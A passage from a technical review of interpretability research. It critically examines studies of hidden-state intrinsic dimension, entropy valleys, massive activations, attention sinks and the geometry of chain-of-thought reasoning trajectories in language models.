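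The last row is closest to what the next layer would receive, because most current models apply layer normalisation before attention and before the MLP, which removes the difference in length. Learned scaling factors complicate this in real models, but the entropy of the residual stream can still be very low when the ordinary tokens, once normalised, are as varied as before.

### Measurements and an ablation

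In Pythia 410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the theorem's bound on entropy nearly equalled the measured value throughout the valley. The alignment term αR was small compared with M, so the length of the first token's hidden-state vector almost entirely determined σ₁.

They also ran six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems and compared how the measurements changed from each layer to the next. Across models, changes in the first token's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy (standard deviation 0.18) and 0.58 with changes, one layer later, in the share of heads that used the first token as a sink (standard deviation 0.25). LLaMA3 8B was an outlier because its first token was already very long in nearly every layer, which left few changes to correlate. In the other models, one or two large jumps probably account for much of the correlation.

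The entropy valley depends on the length of the first token's vector relative to the others. In Gemma 7B, token vectors start out long, and the valley forms when the ordinary ones shrink. In most models, the ordinary vectors grow in the later layers, the ratio of lengths falls from over 1,000 to below 10, and entropy then recovers.

An ablation, which removes one part of a model to see what changes, gives causal evidence. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the first MLP's contribution to the first token only. The first token's hidden state then stayed within about twice the length of the others, and the valley disappeared, with entropy remaining at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The share of attention heads with a sink at the first token fell from at least 85% to zero.

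The size of the recovery depends on the unit of entropy, which the paper gives inconsistently, stating these values in bits but labeling the plotted quantity "normalized entropy". An entropy of 0.5 bits would mean an effective rank of only 1.4, so one direction would still dominate. If 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum, a 100-token prompt could have an effective rank of up to 10. The second reading better fits the description of a vanished valley.

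In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in several stages. Removing one stage only made the valley shallower, while removing all of them eliminated it. In some models, attention sinks survived even though entropy had recovered, so massive activations are more firmly linked to the valley than to sinks.

Skean and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and on written chains of thought. Qwen 2.5-Math had higher prompt entropy, which varied less between examples. They conclude that chain-of-thought fine-tuning preserves more context for multi-step reasoning. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of that fine-tuning from the effect of the extra mathematical training. Entropy would also rise if the first token's vector were shorter relative to the others. Repeating the measurement without the first token would help to show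 whether this explains the difference.

The same study compared Llama3 with two versions that other researchers had adapted for embedding tasks. Both were less sensitive than the original to small changes in the input, but one had higher prompt entropy than the original and the other had lower. Higher entropy is therefore not a reliable sign of better representations.

### Why the peak and the valley can coexist

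The dimension peak in Cheng and colleagues' study comes from a last-token cloud, which leaves out each prompt's first token, while the entropy valley comes from a prompt cloud, which includes it. If 1,000 prompts all had the same enormous first-token state but their last-token states spread evenly over 20 directions, each prompt cloud would have an entropy close to zero, and the last-token cloud would have a dimension of about 20.

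The measured dimension also depends on the type of measure. Mabrok's cloud includes every position, and presumably some massive first tokens, yet its dimension still peaks in the middle layers. A few distant points hardly affect TwoNN, but a single one can determine a spectral measure, because spectral measures weight each point by its squared distance from the origin or the mean.

Neither pattern shows that a model loses needed distinctions in its middle layers, and a test by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggests that it keeps many of them. They used several models to answer multiple-choice science questions from the hidden states at each layer. When they converted these states into next-token probabilities with the model's output matrix, accuracy stayed largely flat until about halfway through the network and then rose. When they instead trained a linear probe at each layer, accuracy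 was highest between 25% and 75% of the way through, where entropy was low. The low-entropy layers therefore contained information about the answers that the output matrix could not yet decode.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information in the early layers, compress it in the middle layers and refine it for output in the final layers. They argue that the middle layers produce good embeddings because compression discards irrelevant detail. The probe results fit this account, but the entropy valley adds little support, because one token with a large hidden-state norm can produce it even if the other tokens' states don't change.

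### Where massive activations arise

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early steps in the network create massive activations, and a few late steps cancel them by adding large values of the opposite sign. Qwen3 8B has 72 steps, counting attention and the MLP separately. Step 14 creates the massive activations, and steps 70 and 72 remove them. The values that the steps in between add to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. This explains why Skean and colleagues saw the marked drop in entropy only after the residual addition.

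The MLP that creates a massive activation works roughly like a squaring device. Let h be a token's normalised vector, and let s be a particular direction that the model has learned. The output in an affected coordinate is approximately

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

where λ is very large for those few coordinates. Doubling a token's component along s quadruples the output. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt, and this turns it towards s. In each of seven models, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations in the first position, but they rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them, because some early heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

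In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that massive activations first emerge at a single layer. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7, where the normalisation step and the MLP together amplify the first token. After that layer, the token's state has nearly the same direction whatever the input. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to remove several stages in Pythia and Qwen2, which suggests that a single layer does not account for the full effect in every model.

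### Whether massive activations have a function

One proposed function is to limit how much attention mixes tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that a head can add almost nothing by attending to the first token, because that token's value vector is close to zero. A head that gives 90% of its weight to such a token adds only a tenth of the average it would otherwise take from the rest. This would slow the convergence that repeated averaging causes, so a layer with very low prompt entropy could be keeping the representations of ordinary tokens distinct.

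Shi and colleagues provide evidence that trained models do rely on the first token's state. They set some of its coordinates to zero in the input to attention, starting with those that have the largest normalisation weights, at every layer after the massive activation emerges. Without any retraining for the change, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had the following average scores on five benchmarks:

| Coordinates set to zero | Average score |
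|---|---|
| None | 64.4 |
| 10% | 64.9 |
| 70% | 64.6 |
| 100% | 37.9 |

Partial masking made little difference, with only small gains. Full masking was very damaging, but the model scored 62.2 after being fine-tuned with the full mask in place, so it could largely adapt. The damage also varied by task. In a version fine-tuned for mathematics, full masking without retraining left accuracy at about 21% on school problems and reduced it from 43% to 38% on a harder set. Because the full mask removes everything attention could read from the first token, these results show that the token's state is useful, but they don't show that its extreme size is useful.

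Sun and colleagues tested the size more directly by training models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch with different designs. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the next token, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
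| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for attention scores | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Massive activations shrank by a factor of 7 to 40 without worsening perplexity. Attention sinks remained common under three of the four changes, so they do not require massive activations. The fourth change, the gate, also removed most sinks, which suggests that sinks substitute for an explicit way to switch heads off. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation above 12,000 but made perplexity slightly worse.

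The evidence therefore supports the claim that attention sinks serve a function in standard models, but not that models need massive activations. Deleting massive activations from LLaMA3 8B removed its sinks because that model had learned to create sinks through them, but a model trained with a different design can learn to create sinks another way. Sun and colleagues did not report prompt entropy for their new models. However, if the first token's vector is no longer much longer than the rest, the theorem no longer implies a valley, and a model without a valley could predict text just as well.

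## Dimension along generated chains of thought

The layer-by-layer studies above measured hidden states while models processed finished texts. Several studies from 2026 examined reasoning trajectories, which form while a model generates a solution. The broadest of these studies found that the trajectories' intrinsic dimension was often below ten and concluded that models specialise as they reason. The low values are plausible, but the evidence for specialisation is weak.

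### Trajectories in four model families

Ma and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion. They also tested three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The prompts came from the "Other" part of the MMLU exam, which mixes conceptual, linguistic and commonsense questions. Each model generated one answer per prompt at a sampling temperature of 0.7.

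For every answer and layer, they collected the newest token's hidden state at each step and estimated the dimension from each state's 20 nearest neighbours. Their estimator, TLE, also uses the distances between those neighbours. They then took a plain average of the estimates over all the states in an answer. This is never lower than the inverse average described earlier, so the averaging method does not explain the low results.

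The estimates fell quickly over the early layers and then levelled off, often below ten. Newer models reached low values more consistently than older or weaker ones. However, models with lower dimensions did not reliably reason better, and some did worse. Ma and colleagues therefore argue that good reasoning also needs a rich vocabulary space and enough variation within the few remaining dimensions.

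Their case for specialisation rests on the near-full dimension of the vocabulary embeddings, which cannot show what survives in later layers. A study by Jaca and colleagues also casts doubt on the estimate itself. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the same models, they found that the correlation dimension of the roughly 150,000 vocabulary embeddings was far lower than that of random vectors of the same width. Estimates of correlation dimension are often too low in high-dimensional spaces, but that bias would affect the random vectors too.

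A fairer comparison would measure the dimension of hidden states from a single solution and from many unrelated texts at the same layer. Even then, a lower dimension for the solution might only mean that one solution is less varied than many texts.

Ma and colleagues also divided their prompts into 13 question types and added the types one at a time. The dimension of the trajectories grew more slowly in models with higher-dimensional vocabularies, which they interpret as greater stability. The meaning of this result depends on how they combined the answers. They say they estimated a dimension for each answer and then summarised across answers, but such an average rises only if the added questions produce higher-dimensional answers than the earlier ones. If they instead pooled all the answers into one cloud of points, its dimension could rise just because the questions differed more from each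 other.

### What information volume measures

To argue that low dimension does not mean lost information, Ma and colleagues compute an "information volume" for each trajectory:

V = ½ ln det(I + (d/T) Z Zᵀ)

Here d is the model's width, T is the number of generated tokens, and Z is the matrix of centred hidden states, with one column per token. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the formula becomes

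V = ½ [ln(1 + dλ₁) + ln(1 + dλ₂) + …]

In the models tested, V rose with depth while intrinsic dimension fell. Ma and colleagues conclude that deeper layers suppress noise and amplify variation that matters for the task.

But V also rises if the hidden states merely get longer. Doubling every vector multiplies each eigenvalue by four. For a direction where dλ is much larger than 1, this adds ½ ln 4, or ln 2, to V. If there are r such directions, V rises by about r ln 2, which is 69 for every 100 directions. The cigar-shaped cloud from earlier, with eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, shows how much this matters:

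| Cloud | Participation ratio | Information volume |
|---|---|---|
| Cigar in a model 4,096 wide | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Same total variance, spread evenly over three directions | 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Original cigar with every vector doubled | 1.5 | 15.6 |
| Original cigar in a model 8,192 wide, with zeros in the extra coordinates | 1.5 | 14.6 |

Doubling the length of the vectors raises V by more than twice as much as spreading the variance evenly does. Hidden states in language models generally get longer with depth, so V would tend to rise even if the later layers added no information. But a change in length alone would not lower the intrinsic dimension, so the shape of the trajectories must also have changed.

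In coding theory, the formula approximates the amount of information needed to record a vector with a fixed absolute error, so vectors with larger norms need more digits. A transformer has no such fixed error, because normalisation removes most differences in norm before the next attention or MLP step, and the rounding error of bfloat16 numbers grows roughly in proportion to their size.

V also depends on the length of the answer, because T centred states span at most T − 1 directions. If the states are random vectors with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, V is about 2,600 for a 500-token answer and about 8,700 for a 2,000-token answer. A model that writes longer answers can therefore have a higher V even if its individual hidden states are no more informative.

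### A health score that grows with width

Ma and colleagues combine their three quantities into a "reasoning health" score:

H = ln(D_vocabulary) × V / e^(0.1 × D_trajectory)

D_vocabulary is the estimated dimension of the vocabulary embeddings, and D_trajectory is that of the reasoning trajectories. Each extra trajectory dimension lowers the score by about 10%. The factor of 0.1 was fixed in advance, and the score was computed without using correct answers. On every benchmark checked, the score's rank correlation with the models' published results was above 0.9. The full score also did better than trajectory dimension, either alone or combined with V.

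These correlations are less impressive than they would be among models of similar size, because this set ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and larger models generally do better on benchmarks. Larger models also tend to be wider, and width affects the score through both V and D_vocabulary. It appears directly in V, and it largely determines D_vocabulary if the vocabulary embeddings nearly fill the available space.

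Suppose a trajectory has a variance of 1 in each of 499 directions and an intrinsic dimension of 8. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has a width of 896 and the largest 8,192. Moving the trajectory from the smaller space to the larger one, with zeros in the new coordinates, raises V from about 1,700 to about 2,250. If D_vocabulary equals the width, the health score rises by 76%, although the trajectory has not changed. The intrinsic dimension would have to rise from 8 to about 13.6 to cancel this increase.

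Ma and colleagues do not report how well parameter count alone predicts the same benchmarks, so it is unknown how much their score adds. They say that vocabulary dimension is not a proxy for model size, but it would be if its value were close to the model's width. A better test would compare models in their set that have the same architecture and width but different training, such as Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. If the score tracks reasoning quality and not just size, it should rank such pairs correctly.

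### Controls that change nothing

Ma and colleagues describe three controls for the low dimension of their trajectories. They shuffled the token order within each trajectory, replaced the questions with prompts that needed little thought, and cut long answers short. They report that none of these reproduced the stable, compact trajectories, but give no numbers.

Shuffling the states in a trajectory cannot have this effect. Intrinsic dimension does not depend on the order of the points, as explained earlier, and neither does V, because Z Zᵀ is a sum over tokens. Shuffling the words and running the model again would produce new hidden states and could be a useful control, but their methods section describes shuffling the trajectory.

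The other two controls could be informative if the figures were available. A low dimension for undemanding prompts would suggest that low dimension is a feature of generated text in general. Separating repeated tokens would be another useful check. In a long answer, a common word can occur far more than 20 times, so all 20 neighbours of one of its states may come from the same word. The estimate would then describe how context changes that word's state, as in the noun experiment by Osman and colleagues, rather than how the solution moves from one idea to another.

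Ma and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The newest token's hidden state leaves out computation spread over other positions and attention heads. Their prompts resemble benchmark questions rather than everyday use. They do not know whether the pattern extends to systems that handle images or generate text in other ways.

### Larger models and the number 501

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to test whether model size changes the geometry of reasoning. The prompts cover court opinions, science questions, programming tasks and school mathematics. Each model generated up to 512 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. All measurements use the last layer.

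The main measure is the 95% count, which Anderson computes in two ways. The global count covers one hidden state per prompt, and the local count is the median over individual solutions. The last column of this table is the local count implied by the reported ratios of global to local:

| Domain | Prompts | Global count, 8B → 70B | Global/local ratio, 8B → 70B | Implied local count, 8B → 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
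| Law | 5,000 | 501 → 274 | 9.82 → 0.98 | 51 → 280 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 → 501 | 9.82 → 9.82 | 51 → 51 |
| Science | 500 | 237 → 235 | 4.65 → 1.03 | 51 → 228 |
| Code | 164 | 115 → 92 | 1.12 → 1.10 | 103 → 84 |

Anderson concludes that legal reasoning "crystallises" in the larger model, while scientific and mathematical reasoning remain "liquid". However, the global count is based on the hidden state of the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, so it describes how the models represent questions rather than how they reason about them.

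The value 501 also looks like a ceiling. It appears in three of the eight conditions, although the mathematics prompts could span up to 4,096 directions in the smaller model and 7,472 in the larger one. If a program computed only 500 components, counted those at which the running total was still below 95%, and added one, it would return 501 whenever all 500 together fell short of 95%. Similarly, a limit of 50 would produce a local count of 51. The reported ratios fit this explanation, since 501/51 is 9.82 and 237/51 is 4.65. However, Anderson mentions no such limits, and some local counts exceed 51, so a limit of 50 cannot have applied everywhere.

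If 501 is a ceiling, the mathematics result is not evidence that size makes no difference, because the true counts could be 600 in one model and 3,000 in the other. The fall in law would still be real and might be larger than reported. Model size would not be the only possible cause, though, because the models come from different releases. Llama 3.1 can process much longer texts than Llama 3, which may matter for court opinions.

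Anderson also reports that the larger model "untangled" legal reasoning, citing a tenfold fall in the global/local ratio. Most of this fall comes from the local count, which rose by a factor of about 5.5, while the global count fell by a factor of 1.8. If the smaller model's local count was capped at 51, much of the apparent untangling is an artefact of the cap.

Anderson calls code the most compact domain, but samples of equal size might reverse the ranking, because the 164 code prompts can span only 163 directions. The code prompts needed 56–71% of the directions available to them, whereas the science prompts needed about 47% of theirs.

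Anderson also proposes that favourable geometry lets a small network predict the end of a solution from its beginning. On legal questions, such a network reached 63.6% accuracy, ten percentage points above the baselines. But Anderson trained it on the 8-billion-parameter model, whose legal reasoning had supposedly not crystallised, so the result does not show that crystallisation makes solutions easier to predict.

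### Why independent points appear to zigzag

In all eight conditions, consecutive steps of the trajectory had an average cosine similarity between −0.40 and −0.42. Independent random points produce nearly the same value, but Anderson interprets it as a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and the MLP push in opposing directions.

Let h₀, h₁ and h₂ be three independent hidden states with the same mean, each with a total variance of σ²:

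1. The step from h₀ to h₁ is h₁ − h₀, and the next step is h₂ − h₁.
2. Both steps contain h₁, with opposite signs. Their average inner product is −σ², because the other products cancel on average.
3. Each step has an average squared length of 2σ², because it combines two independent states.
4. In a high-dimensional space, where these quantities vary little, the cosine is close to −σ²/2σ², or −0.5.

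Suppose now that each state has a correlation of ρ with the one before it, and that this correlation decays geometrically, so that states two steps apart have a correlation of ρ². The average cosine is then

−(1 − ρ)/2

A correlation of 0.2 gives a cosine of −0.4, close to what Anderson found, while an ordinary random walk gives 0. The reported value therefore suggests that successive last-layer states are only weakly related, and no special oscillation is needed to explain it. Also, attention and the MLP alternate from layer to layer within the computation for a single token, whereas this cosine compares the finished states of successive tokens.

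The correlation of only 0.2 between successive states makes the random-walk explanation for low-dimensional trajectories less likely, because that explanation requires successive states to be close together. With this correlation, a high-dimensional random process would have a participation ratio of about 92% of its number of steps, or roughly 460 for 500 tokens. If successive last-layer states are as weakly correlated in the trajectories that Ma and colleagues measured, smooth movement cannot explain their low dimension. However, they tested different models, and earlier layers may behave differently.

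Anderson also measured how closely each solution's overall displacement, from the last prompt token to the final generated token, matched the average displacement. The match rose from 0.72 to 0.94 for law and was about 0.95 for mathematics in both models. Solutions that followed different routes could still have similar displacements, because the chat format gives every prompt the same last token and many answers may end with the same stop token.

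### From the first layer to the last

Jaca and colleagues measured the correlation dimension of hidden-state trajectories in their 1.5-billion-parameter model while it wrote long answers, such as a review of spacecraft propulsion. By this measure, the first-layer states resembled random vectors, except that repeated tokens produced identical points. The last-layer states had a much lower dimension. Because the exact value depended on the choice of distance measure, they treat the low dimension as a sign of structure rather than a precise measurement.

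In most of their experiments, they always chose the most likely token. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.6, the low-dimensional pattern in the last layer broke down, while the first layer barely changed. They suggest that randomness suppresses the chaotic dynamics they see in the model. This is hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues, who found low dimensions in the same model at a temperature of 0.7. One possible explanation is repetition, since always choosing the most likely token tends to produce more repeated phrases, which return the model to nearly the same states. Comparing texts with similar amounts of repetition would test this.

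Jaca and colleagues also marked which pairs of moments in an answer had similar states. In the last layer, these pairs formed blocks, meaning the trajectory stayed in one region for a while before jumping to another. The jumps often coincided with a change of subject, so a low dimension in the last layer may partly reflect how long an answer stays on one topic.

Another of their experiments shows how much information the newest hidden state can leave out. They slightly changed the prompt's embeddings and compared the two resulting answers. In about 90% of pairs, the answers matched token for token at first, and the distance between their newest states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the trajectories quickly separated.

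They next limited attention to a window of recent tokens. With a medium-sized window, the answers never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window while the generated tokens were still identical. With a large window, the answers eventually diverged. The earlier tokens' states had therefore preserved a difference that had little effect on the newest state. A narrow trajectory of newest states does not show that the model as a whole has lost such differences.

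### A dip in the middle layers

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* reports a different layer profile in Qwen3-8B-Base, where the dimension of generated solutions to school mathematics problems was lowest in the middle layers. The method resembles that of Ma and colleagues and uses 20 neighbours per state, but it pools states across questions, so the estimate also reflects differences between questions. It uses at most 30 tokens per solution, which covers little more than the opening of most solutions. Ma and colleagues follow each solution to its end, or to the 15,000-token limit, and find that its dimension falls and then levels off.

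The paper also tests which information the middle layers add. Its inputs follow abstract patterns written in two separate vocabularies, so ABBA can appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". Each input contains two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. A probe trained on one vocabulary then identifies the pattern in the other. The probes did best in the middle layers, where the last visible word became harder to identify. This looks like task-specific compression, since continuing the sequence depends more on the pattern than on the particular words.

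However, the probes read only what each layer adds to the residual stream, so a word missing from the addition can still be present in the hidden state. The first three words also narrow the six possible patterns to two, so a probe that recognised only those words would be right half the time, rather than the one time in six expected by chance. The two results suggest the same conclusion, but they describe different sets of vectors, since the low dimension comes from mathematics solutions and the probe results come from artificial word patterns.

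Removing attention heads gives some evidence that the middle layers matter for reasoning. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy on mathematics problems fell fastest when researchers started by removing the heads that seemed to combine information most, which were mainly in the middle layers. The experiment did not separate the effect of dimension from the effects of everything else those heads do.

### Dimension at each step of a solution

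Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, compare many solutions at the same step, whereas a trajectory combines all the steps of one solution. They ran Qwen3-32B on 4,407 worked answers to school mathematics problems and recorded its next-token log-probabilities at each position. They then counted how many principal components accounted for 80% of the variance across solutions.

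The count stayed roughly constant as the solutions progressed. It was similar when the model was told to give only the answer, so written reasoning did not noticeably narrow the cloud of log-probabilities. However, the model was reading human-written solutions, and hidden states may behave differently from log-probabilities because the output matrix can stretch some directions of a hidden state and shrink others.

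The dimension d matters for their theory of why reasoning in steps helps. Under several assumptions about how smoothly predictions vary, the error of choosing among N answers grows as N^(2/d). Splitting the choice into n steps with m options each, where mⁿ = N, gives a total error proportional to n × m^(2/d). With a million possible answers and six steps of ten options each:

| Assumed dimension d | Direct answer | Six steps |
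|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 60 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

The values are relative errors within each row, not probabilities. Working in steps helps a lot if d is 2 but does harm if d is 20. In the theory, d is a local dimension, defined by how the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as data are added. Nadgir and colleagues mainly use a linear count, which can be much larger. They report that non-linear methods also give a roughly constant dimension, but the theory depends on the dimension's actual value as well as its constancy.

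The same study found that the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, was about ten times lower along worked mathematics solutions than in ordinary text. Its uncertainty about a direct answer was close to that for ordinary text. The dimension was similar for worked solutions and direct answers, so it did not reflect how certain the model was.

### Hidden states as stages of reasoning

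Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, use the order of the hidden states, which does not affect their dimension. They compared four base models with four versions trained for reasoning, taking the hidden state at the end of each sentence from one layer of each model. An encoder compressed these states into fewer dimensions. A statistical model then divided each solution into a small number of recurring "regimes", each with its own rule for predicting the next state.

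The encoder imposes the low dimension, so its size says nothing about the original trajectories. The regimes do reveal a difference in order. In all four pairs, the reasoning model's switches between regimes were further from random. The evidence for persistence, which gives the paper its title, is more mixed:

| Model pair | Chance of staying in a regime, base → reasoning | Effective number of regimes, base → reasoning |
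|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 4.6 → 4.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 2.6 → 5.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.78 → 0.77 | 3.0 → 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 5.3 → 5.6 |

Persistence barely changed in two of the pairs. But the reasoning models in those pairs used about twice as many regimes, and a random process with more regimes would stay in the same one less often. The same persistence can therefore be a larger departure from chance.

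Shuffling the sentences sharply reduced persistence and made the regimes worse at predicting the next state than a simple linear model. The method depends on order, so shuffling could affect the result, unlike in the control that Ma and colleagues describe. The differences between base and reasoning models remained when Harrasse and colleagues considered only problems that both models solved.

In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used probes to test how much the last-layer state reveals about the correct answer. They trained the probes on seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, using logic puzzles, deduction problems, mathematics and a factual control task. For states taken before the models began to write, further training of the models usually raised probe scores by less than five percentage points, although it greatly improved the written answers. On true-or-false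 mathematics questions, the largest gains were 11 points for the probes and 49 for the written answers.

As the models wrote their solutions, the correct answer became easier to decode from the last-layer state on the reasoning tasks but not on the factual one. The content of the written reasoning explained most of this change, and extra computation alone did not help. The last-layer state therefore gains task-relevant information during reasoning, which counts against the idea that it steadily degrades. However, a finished solution usually contains its answer, so the last state may only encode an answer the model has already written. Decoding the answer at the end also does not show that the model kept every intermediate result it needed.

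### Agreement between matched measurements

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different clouds or different kinds of dimension:

| Study | Point cloud | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | One generated answer | TLE, 20 neighbours | Often below 10 after the early layers |
| Jaca and colleagues | One generated answer | Correlation dimension | Near-random in the first layer, low in the last |
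| Anderson | One generated answer | 95% count | 51 to about 280, with 51 possibly a ceiling |
| Anderson | Last prompt token of many prompts | Levina–Bickel, 10 neighbours | About 15 to 25 |
| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | Tokens pooled from 50 solutions | Levina–Bickel, 20 neighbours | Lowest in the middle layers |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Many solutions at the same step | 80% count of log-probabilities | Roughly constant along the solution |

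The studies by Ma and colleagues and by Jaca and colleagues match most closely. Both used distance-based estimators on single generated answers and found a low dimension in the last layer and a higher one near the input, although they disagree about the effect of sampling. For last-token clouds, Anderson's nearest-neighbour estimates of 15 to 25 are close to the peak values of 14 to 21 that Doimo and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions, though the layers and models differ.

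Anderson's much larger counts for single answers are consistent with the values below ten. A trajectory can have a low intrinsic dimension and still extend over many linear directions, as the closed curve in 100 dimensions described earlier does.

How dimension varies across layers remains unsettled, because no two of these studies used the same point cloud and estimator at every layer. None of them tested whether specific intermediate results, such as a carried digit, can still be decoded from the states whose dimension they measured. Measuring both dimension and decodability in the same states would test the claim of specialisation much more directly than a comparison with vocabulary embeddings.

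## Whether low dimension accompanies wrong answers and repetition

An influential comparison from 2024 found that a model's wrong answers came from higher-dimensional hidden states than its right ones, the opposite of what we would expect if losing dimension damaged reasoning. Later studies mostly find that the hidden states of right and wrong solutions both occupy few dimensions but differ in where they lie or how they move. Narrow trajectories accompany failed answers most clearly in repetition loops, but the repetition may cause the narrowing.

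### False answers had a higher dimension

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, had two Llama-2 models answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They took the hidden state of each answer's last token at one middle layer. They then used a corrected version of the Levina–Bickel estimator to estimate each answer's local dimension from its 500 nearest neighbours among the other answers. In a sample of 1,000 general-knowledge answers, the average dimension was 8.7 for correct answers and 12.0 for incorrect ones. In a sample from a dataset of questions about a passage, the average was 14.0 for correct answers and 16.1 for incorrect ones.

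AUROC measures how well this score detects errors. It is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The strongest baseline was semantic entropy, which samples ten answers to a question and measures how much their meanings vary. Without worked examples in the prompt, local dimension averaged 0.746 for the 7-billion-parameter model, against 0.694 for semantic entropy. For the 13-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.764 and 0.736. With five worked examples on one dataset, however, semantic entropy did slightly better for the larger model, at 0.781 against 0.769.

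Yin and colleagues suggest that a false answer needs more dimensions because it mixes two distributions, the human text of the prompt and the model's continuation. A simpler possibility is that the estimator gives high values to unusual answers. An isolated point is far from all its neighbours, so its distances to them are nearly equal, which raises the estimate. Detection of false answers also improved as the number of neighbours approached the size of the whole dataset, where the score depends little on local structure.

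Answer length may also play a part. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.5. In its usual form, this score penalises extra words. Against the reference "James Coburn", the reply "The title role was played by James Coburn" scores 0.4 and counts as false. Yin and colleagues report that other labelling rules gave similar results, but comparing answers of equal length would test the effect of length more directly.

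### Uncertain text had a higher dimension

A model may also be less sure of its false answers, and uncertainty is correlated with higher dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues compared the dimension of each prompt cloud with the model's average surprisal on that passage. They found a positive correlation in all four models, starting in the early layers. The passages were all the same length, so length cannot explain the correlation.

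Their explanation starts from the logits, the scores that softmax converts into next-token probabilities. In Llama 3 8B, the log of the logits' dimension had a correlation of 0.6 with the average entropy of the predictions, which corresponds to about 36% of the variance. They illustrate the link with a toy model in which K tokens are possible and every set of probabilities over them is equally likely. The average entropy is then

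1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

If the probabilities of the possible tokens are drawn uniformly at random, their average entropy is 0.5 nats for two tokens, 1.9 for ten and 4.2 for a hundred. With more possible tokens, the probabilities can also vary in more directions, so entropy grows with the log of dimension.

Softmax does not force a relationship between dimension and entropy in general. Multiplying every logit by 5 does not change any nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension, but for two tokens whose logits differ by 1, it cuts the entropy from 0.58 to 0.04 nats. Viswanathan and colleagues say that a general proof is still missing. The results of Nadgir and colleagues also count against a fixed link, since uncertainty was far lower for worked solutions than for direct answers while the dimension was similar.

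### Before the answer begins

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 open models on multiple-choice questions, using point clouds of the hidden states at each prompt's last token. They compared models with each other, not one model's right and wrong answers. In the Llama family, a lower dimension at the last layer tended to go with higher accuracy, but the correlation's strength varied greatly between datasets. The correlation disappeared among models that beat the baseline accuracy.

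One plausible reason is that dimension at the last layer reflects commitment to an answer format. A model that always chose "A" could have nearly identical final states for every question and do no better than chance. Joshi and colleagues found that accuracy, read from successive layers, often rose sharply around or just after the layer where dimension peaked. They treat this as a correlation, and a model could narrow its options in the same way when it commits to a wrong answer.

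In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) measured hidden states immediately before the first word of a reply in three models on three benchmarks, with 200 questions for each combination and three kinds of prompt. Vera calculated dimension as the participation ratio across all the questions in a condition. This gives one number for 200 questions, so it cannot predict which of them the model will get wrong.

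For individual questions, Vera used the entropy of the first token and linear probes. Entropy was a weak predictor, and its average moved in different directions when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model and task | Accuracy, direct → step by step | Entropy in bits, direct → step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | 11.0% → 50.0% | 2.39 → 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 19.0% → 79.5% | 1.57 → 4.53 |
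| Qwen-2.5-7B, multiple-choice science | 81.0% → 52.0% | 0.67 → 1.57 |

The first token may only determine how a reply opens, so its entropy is a poor measure of confidence in the answer. In the Qwen case, the probes had an AUROC of 0.69 even though step-by-step prompting had reduced accuracy by 29 points, so the states held some information about whether the answer would be correct. However, the probes were clearly above chance in only three of the nine step-by-step conditions. Many fitted their training questions almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones.

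### How right and wrong solutions differ

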